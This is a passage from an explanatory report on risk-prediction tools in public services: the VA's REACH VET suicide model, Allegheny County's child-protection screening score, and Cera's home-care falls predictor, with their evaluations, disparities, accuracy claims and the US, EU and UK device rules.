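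The VA argues that the model is needed because asking patients about suicidal thoughts isn't enough. McCarthy notes that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on a standard question about such thoughts. Because the model uses patients' records, it can flag people who haven't told anyone they are having these thoughts.

The model also misses nearly everyone who dies by suicide. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the original version to five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients a month died by suicide, and only 3.4 were among the 6,276 the model flagged. Preventing every death among flagged patients would have reduced the monthly total by only 2%. Flagged patients were still at far higher risk than other patients, and about one in 19 attempted or died by suicide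 within 30 days.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied outcomes for flagged veterans. People tend to enter the top 0.1% at an especially bad time, so many would improve without extra help. To allow for this, the researchers compared the change in flagged veterans with the change in those just below the threshold. They then compared that difference with the same difference between similar groups from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

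| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per person |
| New safety plan, for those without a recent one | 8 percentage points more likely |
| Mental health admissions | 0.08 fewer per person |
| Recorded suicide attempt | 5 percentage points less likely |
| Death by suicide | No detectable difference |

The fall in recorded attempts is the most important of these results, but its size is uncertain. The estimate was 2 percentage points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and adjusting for only these two characteristics would not normally change a result so much. On the other hand, staff who pay closer attention to a patient may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of a real fall.

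A longer follow-up also found no clear effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, estimated that the suicide rate over 24 months was 8% lower with the programme, but the 95% interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. Detecting a 10% difference over a year would have required about 1.4 million patients. The programme may prevent some deaths, but nobody has shown that it does. Most of the researchers behind both evaluations work for the VA.

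The original model also took too little account of women's risks. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but ignored military sexual trauma, which one in three women veterans report to their VA provider. Version 2.0, in use since June 2025, includes military sexual trauma and partner violence, and leaves out race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that Version 2.0 identifies cases better than the original, but both outcome evaluations concern the original version.

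### Adding care and withholding it

The same prediction error has different consequences depending on what the score is for.

| | Score adds care | Score decides who gets care |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, but not in danger | An unneeded review and phone call | Intensive treatment the person may not need |
| Not flagged, but in danger | The usual care | Less care, or none |

Under the threshold formula in the opening section, a low-burden intervention is worthwhile even when few of the people who get it are in danger. An extra call can therefore be defensible at a positive predictive value far too low for a hospital admission. The same reasoning applies to the crisis message that ChatGPT Health showed inconsistently, since showing it to someone who doesn't need it does little harm.

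A simulation cited by Spittal and colleagues found that follow-up contact could be cost-effective if a model identified as few as 17% of cases at a specificity of 95%. The average model in their review easily meets that standard. Spittal and colleagues object that many people below the threshold would also have benefited from contact. That is a good reason to offer it to everyone if a service can afford to. If it can't, using a score may be better than choosing people at random or favouring the most persistent.

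NICE's wording appears to rule out using risk tools either to withhold care or to add it, because it bars using them to determine who should be offered treatment. The case against withholding care is much stronger, although extra contact has drawbacks too. Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear going into hospital, and an unexpected call about their risk could frighten them.

Extra care for one group can also mean less for another if staff numbers stay the same. Government Executive reports that some VA coordinators said large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who didn't respond. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who refined the original model, said applying a different model to recently hospitalised patients would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same money and effort.

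Staff could also treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. REACH VET reduces that danger by sending them a list of flagged veterans instead of a category for every patient. Harris and colleagues call unflagged patients "lower risk", not "low risk", because a person just outside the top 0.1% may still be in serious danger.

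## The Allegheny screening score in child protection

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical score since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. A wrong flag does more harm here than under REACH VET, where the usual result is an unneeded phone call. An investigation is intrusive and can end with a judge ordering the child's removal from home, but a missed flag can leave a child in danger.

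### From a report to a score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is used only for reports that the county can choose whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation when someone alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other concerns, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate, or to screen it out. The county's Department of Human Services, which runs the tool, reports a workload of more than 80 decisions a day (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

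The screener records the allegation, identifies the people involved and runs the tool, which draws on the county's data warehouse. In 2017 the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about 1 million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017).

The second version of the model, as its developers describe it, is a regression formula that weights 126 variables selected from 451 (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The variables come from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, and from the allegation itself. They include the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth.

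The formula estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The tool converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering 5% of the child records used to build the model. A score of 20 means the child's estimated risk is in the top 5%, not that removal is nearly certain. In the developers' test data, removal followed in about 55% of the cases that scored 20.

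### What the screener sees

The screener gets one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. The software usually shows that score as a number on a bar that runs from green to red. For very high or very low scores, it shows a label instead of the number and sets a default decision.

| | First version (2016–2018) | 2019 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default is to investigate | Removal score of 18 or more | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | 18 or more, with a child under 16 |
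| Default is not to investigate | None | 10 or less, all children 12 or older | 12 or less, all children 7 or older |

The low-risk default now covers younger children and higher scores than it did in 2019, when only 4% of reports met its conditions. About 24% met the conditions for the high-risk default. Screeners see the label instead of the score, so they can't tell an 18 from a 20.

Intake supervisors can override either default, and the 2019 rules required them to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk report. In the tool's first 17 months, about a third of the reports labelled "mandatory screen-in" were not investigated. Once a report is screened in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

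There is no public sign that the thresholds changed in 2025 or 2026, and the county still says it uses the tool. WPXI's *New Allegheny County Department of Human Services director named* (2026) reports that Erin Dalton left as director in March for a post in New York City and that Alex Jutca, the interim director, became the permanent director in September. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reports that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. No outcome appears to be public.

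### How often a high-risk label is right

In the developers' test data, the high-risk label had a positive predictive value of 47.6% and a sensitivity of 53.7%. For 1,000 reports, that works out as follows:

| | Labelled high risk | Not labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 238 | 762 |
| A child is removed within two years | 113 | 98 |
| No child is removed | 125 | 664 |

These figures come from reports the county had investigated. The developers excluded reports the county had screened out, so the model's accuracy on those is less certain, although screeners use the tool on both kinds.

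Whether the score is good enough depends partly on the alternative. The county points to a Californian test that compared a similar model with a checklist social workers fill in by hand. Of the 7% of children the model ranked highest, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked using the checklist. Some of the Allegheny developers ran the test, so it was not independent, but the difference is large.

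What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built models with four local authorities in England to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would become more serious. It set a pass mark in advance of 65% average precision, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all possible thresholds. Its 2020 report, *Machine Learning in Children's Services: Does It Work?*, found that none of the models reached this mark. On average, they missed four out of five children at risk, and when they flagged a child they were wrong six times out of ten. Adding text from social workers' reports did not consistently improve the models.

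The Allegheny tool would almost certainly have failed that test too, since even its top score was followed by removal only about 55% of the time. The two sets of results aren't otherwise comparable, because the outcomes and the children differed. Fixing a pass mark beforehand stops a developer from deciding afterwards that the model's result is good enough. But it doesn't show whether social workers would do better without the model, which an agency needs to know before rejecting it.

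### Removal is not the same as harm

The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which is an action taken by the county and the courts. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An earlier DHS page described it more accurately, as the chance of future removal from home.

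A model trained on removals can count two equally neglected children differently. Suppose the county already knows one child's mother through its jail and addiction services, and a judge orders that child's removal. The other child lives in a family that nobody has reported before, and the neglect goes unnoticed. The model counts the first child as a case and the second as safe. Its scores also affect the data it later learns from, because a high score makes an investigation more likely, which can lead to a removal. Keeping the score from investigators reduces this effect but can't eliminate it.

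The first version of the score also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that part in 2018 because repeated calls often came from custody disputes and Black children were most over-represented at the reporting stage. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores with injuries treated at the hospital that most of the county's children use. They used cancer as a control because a neglect score should not predict it. The table gives the odds of each event after a high-risk report, relative to other reports.

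| | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Cancer (control) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High-risk children did have more injuries, so the score is related to harm as well as to the county's usual practices. The developers conclude that the tool picks out abuse-related injuries specifically, but the control condition, cancer, doesn't support this for children who are not Black. Among these children, being high-risk was associated with about the same increase in the odds of cancer as in the odds of injury from abuse (95% interval for cancer 1.16 to 2.43). Some of the link between the score and injury may therefore reflect which families use the hospital, or chance. The high-risk label was also more weakly associated with injury among Black children.

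The evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford University has the same limitation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action afterwards, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what officials and callers do. A child may go unreported because they are safe or because nobody has noticed the harm.

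Their 2023 follow-up found that the county opened cases for 20% fewer of the reports the tool covers. Case openings fell by a similar proportion for the abuse reports it does not cover, so the tool may not have contributed to the drop.

### When the scores were wrong

A fault in the first version of the tool let researchers see how far screeners relied on the score. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some displayed scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with screeners' decisions. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that spans the tool's introduction in August 2016.

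Screeners responded to the tool by changing which reports they investigated. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in.

They did not rely on the displayed score alone, though. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even one more than 12 points too low.

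Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. Below the top band, inflated scores made little difference to how often they decided not to investigate. Their judgement therefore protected children from being missed more than it protected families from unnecessary investigations.

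The county fairly describes this result as evidence that staff use the tool without relying on it too much. But it doesn't show that screeners recognised particular scores as wrong, because someone who paid most attention to the caller's account and the records would produce the same pattern. Unlike the clinicians misled by wrong advice in the experiments described earlier, these screeners had separate access to the correct records and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that newer staff might behave differently.

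Later research also suggests that such scores play a limited role. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored scores in the middle of the range but noticed very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually kept the decision and explained the difference by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and did not account for context.

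### Racial disparity with and without the screeners

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and other universities compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). These are the corrected shares of children whose reports led to an investigation, or would have if the tool had decided alone.

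| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Used alone, the tool would have more than doubled the gap between Black and white children, but screeners' discretion prevented that. This estimate comes from a simulation that is harsher than the county's actual policy, because it assumes that every child in the researchers' high-risk group, 58% of the total, is investigated. The gap was still wide under the mandatory label alone, which covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children.

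The correction reversed another finding. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected one it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also think it unfair to judge screeners on how well they predict removal, since screeners aren't trying to predict it.

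The Associated Press featured the research in an investigation of the tool, which WHYY published as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. The county replied that the article was inaccurate on several points. It maintains that the tool reduces racial disparity, and its 2024 report cites three studies. The figures below show how much each gap between Black and white children shrank, as a share of its original size.

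| | Investigated | Case opened | Removed from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023 | 32% | 92% | 100% |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2023 | 46% | 91% | 73% |
| Grimon and Mills, 2022 (Larimer County, Colorado) | 50% | – | – |

These reductions seem hard to reconcile with a gap that only fell from 7.8 to 7.1 points. The studies cover different periods and use different methods. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured the change against reports that the tool didn't affect. If the gap grew among those reports and stayed flat among the others, they would count that as a reduction. Two of the three researchers on that study also helped develop the tool. The studies give no sign that screeners using the tool treat Black families worse than they did before, but it is uncertain how much the tool has helped.

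The Colorado study has the strongest design because it was a randomised trial. It also measured something closer to harm, the gap in hospital treatment for children's injuries, which shrank by 56%. The Colorado tool works a little differently, because a team hears the whole allegation read aloud before anyone consults the score (*Better Together?*, 2025).

### Objections from the ACLU and from families

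The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the model's data and weights. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* says the two groups asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no answer by publication, so the county's position has to come from its other documents.

Critics' broadest objection is to the data. Jail, probation and public behavioural health records cover only people who have dealt with those services, and Black and poor families are over-represented among them. A parent who pays privately for therapy leaves no such record. The county replies that screeners already had to review the available records before the tool existed, and did so inconsistently. They screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county also agrees with the ethicists it consulted, who saw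 "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure" (Allegheny County DHS, 2019).

The reply about inconsistency is good, although "highest-risk" presumably means scored highest by the model. The argument from accuracy is weaker. If the county is more likely to notice and remove children from families it already has records on, a model can predict removals very accurately and still overstate the danger in those families. The second version stopped using welfare benefit records, but only because their format had changed.

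The ACLU also objects to the single household score. In its example, the five-year-old alleged victim scores 5, a ten-year-old scores 10 and a fifteen-year-old scores 18, but the screener sees only "high risk". Under this rule, 33% of Black households get the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. The tool scores every child named in a report because the county already had a policy of assessing them all, but that doesn't explain why the screener can't see the three scores. The Colorado tool lists each child's score, though it gives most prominence to the highest.

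Some variables record whether a person has ever been in jail or on juvenile probation, and HRDAG (2023) says that such items cast "permanent suspicion" on families. But many items on the developers' list of variables count only the last 90 days or the last year or two, so a score can fall over time even though the "ever" items remain.

The focus groups in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) raised wider concerns. The 35 participants, who included parents, lawyers and social workers, worried about surveillance and racism, wanted no postcode data in the models, and thought the money spent on the models should go to families instead. In its 2024 report, the county says these concerns "did not appear justified" and notes that participants hadn't seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a reasonable point about racism, but it doesn't address surveillance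 or spending. Although participants objected to postcode data, the second version of the model uses poverty rates, apparently those of the family's neighbourhood.

### What a family can know, contest or correct

The second version's list of variables is public, and the department offers the weights on request. However, the department's earlier web page says that it does not share a family's score beyond call screening. This prevents a high score from prejudicing the investigator, but it also means that a parent under investigation has no obvious way to learn that a score of 19 contributed to the decision to investigate.

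The county's published material describes no way to appeal a score. A supervisor can override the default, but only before the family knows there is a decision to dispute. Parents can dispute the allegation with the investigator, and a judge has to approve a child's removal, but neither step includes a review of the score.

Correcting the data is harder still. The ACLU and HRDAG found that there was no way to amend past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both. If the warehouse attached someone else's jail record to a father with a similar name, the error could raise his children's scores every time anybody reported the family, and he would have no reason to look for it. The fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied changed scores for months, and a family could not have detected it. The county found it and allowed researchers to publish the details, which many organisations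 would not have done.

Screeners could not have explained a score to a parent either. Those interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues in 2022 did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some ran the tool again with slightly different details to see what changed, and one asked the researcher how it worked. The county has since planned a training module for screeners, but its 2024 list of improvements includes no way for families to check a score.

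## Falls prediction in home care

In March 2025, NHS England publicised software from Cera that warns home-care staff in England which clients are likely to fall. Cera is a private company that mostly provides care on behalf of the NHS and councils. NHS England gave much less detail about the software than the Allegheny tool's developers gave about theirs. They published its sensitivity, positive predictive value and a list of its variables.

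### The claim and its wording

The software "can predict a patient's risk of falling with 97% accuracy", according to NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* (2025). The wording is odd because whether one person falls can't show if an estimated risk of 5% was right. It most likely means that 97% of the tool's predictions, whether "fall" or "no fall", were correct. Press reports such as The Independent's *Use of AI software that predicts falls and illnesses* shortened the claim to predicting falls with 97% accuracy. NHS England did not state what period the predictions cover, how many falls the tool missed, or who tested it.

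NHS England also described the tool as "preventing as many as 2,000 falls and hospital admissions each day". The Independent presents similar figures as hopes for a wider rollout, which could prevent up to 250,000 falls and 500,000 admissions a year, or about 2,050 a day in total. The tool can't already have been preventing that many. NHS England says it produced up to 5,000 high-risk alerts a day. Cera has put the risk of a fall for clients in its moderate and high categories at up to 6% a week, so even if every alert was about falls, at most about 300 of each day's 5,000 would precede a fall within a week. The hoped-for reduction in falls alone is about 685 a day, more than twice that.

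### From a visit to a warning

At each visit, the care worker answers questions on a smartphone app. Care workers, relatives and health staff can enter updates, which include blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. The updates also cover less clinical signs, such as a bad night's sleep or a change in mood (Digital Health, *Cera launches new Fall Prediction AI with 83% accuracy*, 2023).

*Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024) describes the model behind an earlier version. The model combines these visit reports with the client's age and other personal details, health conditions, medicines and lifestyle, plus nine items from a falls checklist. Cera took seven of these items from published research and the other two from its own experiments.

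The software sorts clients into risk levels and sends daily alerts to staff at the local branch, who review the care plan and add tasks to it. On the next visit, the care worker might check that the client has had enough to drink, that a walking frame is within reach, and that nothing blocks the way to the toilet or kitchen. The branch can also arrange more visits or contact the family.

With about 2 million visits a month, 5,000 alerts a day is roughly one for every 13 visits. That could be manageable if most alerts lead to a two-minute check, but not if each one needs a full review of the care plan.

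NHS England's *Predictive analytics to assess risk and trigger care interventions* describes how, in 2019 and 2020, managers compared each alert from an older Cera tool, the Concern Predictor, with the care worker's written report before deciding what to do. This was a limited check because the software had analysed the same report. If the care worker didn't notice or record that a client was unsteady, neither the manager nor the software had that information. Allegheny's screeners could catch wrong scores partly because they had separate access to the records. A branch manager would learn more by phoning the client than by rereading the report.

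### How a tool can be 97% accurate and detect nothing

Suppose 30 of 1,000 clients (3%) fall in a given week. A tool that never predicts a fall is right about the other 970, so it is 97% accurate. Any tool with 97% accuracy makes 30 mistakes per 1,000 clients, which could be any mixture of missed falls and false alarms. The first three tools in the table are invented. The fourth is Cera's model, with the 83% accuracy and 61% recall (also called sensitivity) that Heger and colleagues reported in 2024 applied to the same 1,000 clients.

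| | Accuracy | Clients flagged | Falls detected | Falls missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a fall | 97% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Detects half | 97% | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Detects all | 97% | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Cera's 2024 results | 83% | 176 | 18 | 12 | 158 |

Cera's 2024 model is far more useful than a tool that never predicts a fall, even though it is far less accurate. About 10% of the clients it flags would fall that week, compared with 3% of clients overall. The 10% estimate assumes that Cera measured accuracy on a normal mix of clients, not on a sample with extra falls.

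The 3% weekly fall rate is also an assumption. NHS England says about half of people aged 80 and over fall at least once a year, which is a little over 1% a week if the falls are spread evenly, but home-care clients are frailer than most. High accuracy is easier to achieve when falls are rarer or the tool predicts over a shorter period. At 3% a week, only about 0.4% of clients fall on any one day, so a tool that never predicted a fall would be right about 99.6% of the time.

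Cera's accuracy figure rose from 83% at the 2023 launch to 97% in 2025. The rise could come from a better model, a shorter prediction period, a different group of clients or a higher threshold for predicting a fall, which would also make the model miss more falls. Cera does not appear to have published anything that explains the change.

A council or care company deciding whether to buy the tool would need five other figures.

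| Figure | What Cera has made public |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% for the 2024 model, none with the 97% claim |
| Positive predictive value (the share of flagged clients who fall) | No direct figure, but up to 6% a week for clients rated moderate or high risk |
| Period predicted | Seven days for the 2024 model, none with the 97% claim |
| Falls in a comparison group without the tool | None |
| Falls avoided | 20% fewer, from comparisons of the same clients before and after |

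### The published evaluations

No independent evaluation of the falls tool appears to exist. The main evidence that it prevents falls is a conference abstract by five Cera employees, *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024). The abstract reports a six-week pilot with 614 clients at ten branches, in which falls dropped by 20% after the branches began using the alerts, the falls-specific tasks and the care plan reviews.

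Without a comparison group, it is hard to know what caused the drop. As with the veterans flagged by REACH VET, some improvement was likely anyway if branches chose clients at a bad time, such as just after a fall. If the effect is real, it may come from the care plan reviews, which a branch could do for its frailest clients without any software.

The abstract's p-value of 0.00003 is also puzzling. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. At a weekly risk of 6%, 614 people would have about 220 falls in six weeks, and a drop from 220 to 176 would normally give a p-value of about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence. Either these clients fell far more often than 6% a week or the researchers used an unusual test. The abstract doesn't give the number of falls, so readers can't tell which.

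Cera's other pilots provide no stronger evidence. The Independent reported in 2023 on a pilot in which 134 clients had 29 falls in the fortnight before the trial and 23 once the tool was in use. This is also a drop of about 20%, but a difference of six falls could easily be due to chance. Larger pilots followed in July and September 2023, with 800 and 2,254 clients, and Cera again reports a 20% reduction.

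The claim that the software reduces hospital admissions by "up to 70%" seems to come from research on a different product. Digital Health's *Cera AI-led social care forecast to save NHS £1bn a year* attributes a reduction of 52% to 70% to Cera's digital care plan, based on an analysis by Faculty, an AI company that works for Cera. Windle, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *A Retrospective Cohort Study*, found a smaller effect for the same product. Of 392 clients who joined before Cera introduced the digital plan, 14.0% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 7.7% of 297 who joined afterwards. The study suggests that Cera could add prediction later, so its result is not evidence for the falls tool.

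Cera's estimate of what the falls programme could save is much lower than NHS England's figure for the software. Heger and colleagues calculate that a 20% reduction across all 16,000 clients would prevent 602 hospital admissions and save about £5.5 million a year. NHS England credits the software with saving more than £1 million a day, which is over 60 times as much, though that figure presumably covers illnesses as well as falls, and more clients.

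The company still has a reasonable case. Care workers may see a client several times a day, while a GP might see them a few times a year. Because different workers often cover different visits, they may all miss that someone has slept badly all week. Software that reads every report could detect this. Faculty's *Halving hospitalisations and keeping people well at home with AI* reports that a related model predicts 80% of hospital admissions up to a week ahead, though it does not give the number of false alarms. Most of the recommended responses are also easy and harmless. Under the threshold formula in the opening section, checking for a loose rug is worthwhile even if only one in 17 flagged clients would have fallen that week.

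Cera could test the tool properly with data it already collects. It could run the software at a random half of its branches without showing staff the predictions, have all branches carry out the same care plan reviews, and then compare falls. Hiding the predictions would also solve a problem with measuring accuracy in live use, where a client who is flagged, gets help and doesn't fall counts as a false alarm. Other developers have at least tested their predictions on a large scale. *Using NHS data to predict patients' risk of falling*, from the University of Leeds, describes eFalls, a calculator based on GP records that researchers tested on two large sets of patient data, from Wales and England.

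### Why a home differs from a ward

When a sepsis alert appears in hospital, a nurse can usually reach the patient within minutes, take new measurements and call a doctor. A home-care alert goes to a branch office. If it arrives after the morning visit, the client may be alone until teatime. The care worker who comes then may be a different one, with half an hour to prepare a meal, give medicines and read a new instruction about falls.

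Many care workers have no clinical training. They can clear a hallway, but they can't judge whether a new blood pressure tablet is making someone dizzy or change the dose. A warning of "high risk of falling" is therefore useful only if it also names a task the care worker can do, or goes to someone who can deal with the cause, such as a pharmacist or district nurse. NHS England's account of the Concern Predictor also mentions inexperienced care workers and heavy caseloads, which affect the data as well as the response. For example, a worker who has never met the client can't record that her mood has changed.

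Home care clients spend most of the day unobserved, so the tool's record of falls is incomplete. Someone who slips in the bathroom, gets up and tells nobody is recorded as not having fallen, and a prediction of low risk may then be wrongly counted as correct. Clients may keep quiet about another fall because they fear it will mean losing their independence.

That fear has some basis. A daughter who learns that software has rated her father high risk may install a camera, ask him to stop using the stairs, or start looking at care homes. He may be willing to accept some risk to keep going to the garden. A person who moves less also loses strength, which makes a fall more likely. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult who is able to make a decision may make one that others think unwise. If he can't make the decision, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests and consider less restrictive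 options.

Care staff are unsure how this applies to AI. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, sector organisations and 54 people at a session for councils. Participants wanted clearer guidance on consent, mental capacity, deprivation of liberty and cameras that families install. They doubted that consent means much when a person depends on the service and doesn't know what the AI is doing. They also thought pressure to save money could lead councils to use tools before anyone had worked through these questions. The discussions were not formal research, but they show that the problems were still unsolved in August 2026, well after NHS England publicised Cera's tool.

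### English guidance in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Digitising Social Care, a government-backed website for care providers, published advice on AI based on three meetings of providers, according to the Homecare Association's *New guidance on AI in care delivery* (2025). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) updated this advice in September 2026 and has sections on sensors, care planning tools and data analytics. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance issued jointly with the health department in November, is aimed mainly at councils and covers children's and adults' services.

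The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care providers in England, does not approve individual tools. *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, last updated in May 2026, sets out what the CQC expects of providers that use AI. AI should support human decisions, not replace them, and staff need enough training to use it. Providers must monitor its output and have a clear way to deal with any harm. People who use services should have enough information to make informed decisions about their care, including what part AI plays in it.

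These principles don't specify how much evidence a provider should ask for. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital care technologies*, due in spring 2027, is meant to do that, though NICE will not assess individual products. Until then, a small home-care company has to judge claims such as "97% accuracy" largely by itself.

### What to tell clients and relatives

In Lacey's discussions, participants asked what a person needs to understand for consent to be meaningful. For a falls tool, a care manager could cover most of it in a few sentences:

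"We put the notes from each visit into a computer program that looks for signs you might fall in the next week. Most people it flags don't fall, and it misses some people who do. If it flags you, the office may ask us to check a few things or suggest changes. You can ask what we wrote about you, and you can say no to the changes."

The client should also know who else will hear about a warning. Cera's staff can respond to one by contacting the family, so the manager should ask beforehand whether the client wants that and which relative to call. Any relative they call needs to know how small the risk may be. "High risk" could mean a 6% chance of a fall this week, but a daughter who hears only the label, or has read that the software is 97% accurate, may think her father is almost certain to fall.

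Clients and relatives should also know whom to phone at night, and to report new dizziness, a near miss or a change of medicine without waiting for the next visit. Unflagged clients need this advice as much as flagged ones, because at the 2024 model's sensitivity, it would miss about four in ten of the people who fall.

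## What regulators require before a tool is sold

Device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom sorts medical products into classes by risk. The class largely determines whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence for a claim such as "97% accuracy" before the product is sold, so a manager can't assume that a regulator has checked the figure. The class describes the product's risk rather than the patient's, and a tool in the lowest class can still report that someone is at high risk.

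Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads a patient's record and tells a nurse that the patient probably has sepsis.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely class | II, on a scale of I to III | IIb or III, on a scale of I, IIa, IIb and III | IIa or higher, though the maker might argue for I |
| Who checks it before sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A notified body | An approved body, or nobody if it is Class I |
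| Separate AI law | None at federal level | The AI Act | None |

Notified and approved bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess devices. The last column covers only Great Britain because Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

### Four criteria in the United States

In December 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The agency explains how it reads the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it published on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

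1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

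The sepsis tool might meet the first two criteria. FDA (2026) generally treats vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters as ordinary medical information, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, so a tool that used hourly readings would fail the first criterion.

The tool fails the third and fourth criteria however often the nurse takes measurements, because its alert gives a specific diagnosis and the nurse has too little time to check how the software reached it. The FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. The FDA put sepsis-prediction software in Class II when it first authorised such a product in 2024. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show the FDA that a new product is as safe and effective as one already on sale.

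The FDA applies the criteria separately to each function of a product. If Penda sold AI Consult in the US, a reminder that two medicines interact could be exempt, but a red warning about a possible emergency in late pregnancy would be a device function.

None of these regimes would treat the Allegheny score as a medical device, because it does not diagnose or treat anything.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

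The four criteria are in the statute, so the FDA could change only its interpretation of them and its enforcement policy.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Makes the software a device | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | The FDA deleted this statement and lists some risk scores among the software it will leave alone |
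| Advice for time-critical decisions | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 4, and usually criterion 3 as well |
| Automation bias | A reason for failing criterion 3 | A reason for failing criterion 4 |
| Information for the professional | A detailed description of the software and its evidence | Much the same list, with less detail and the most useful facts first |

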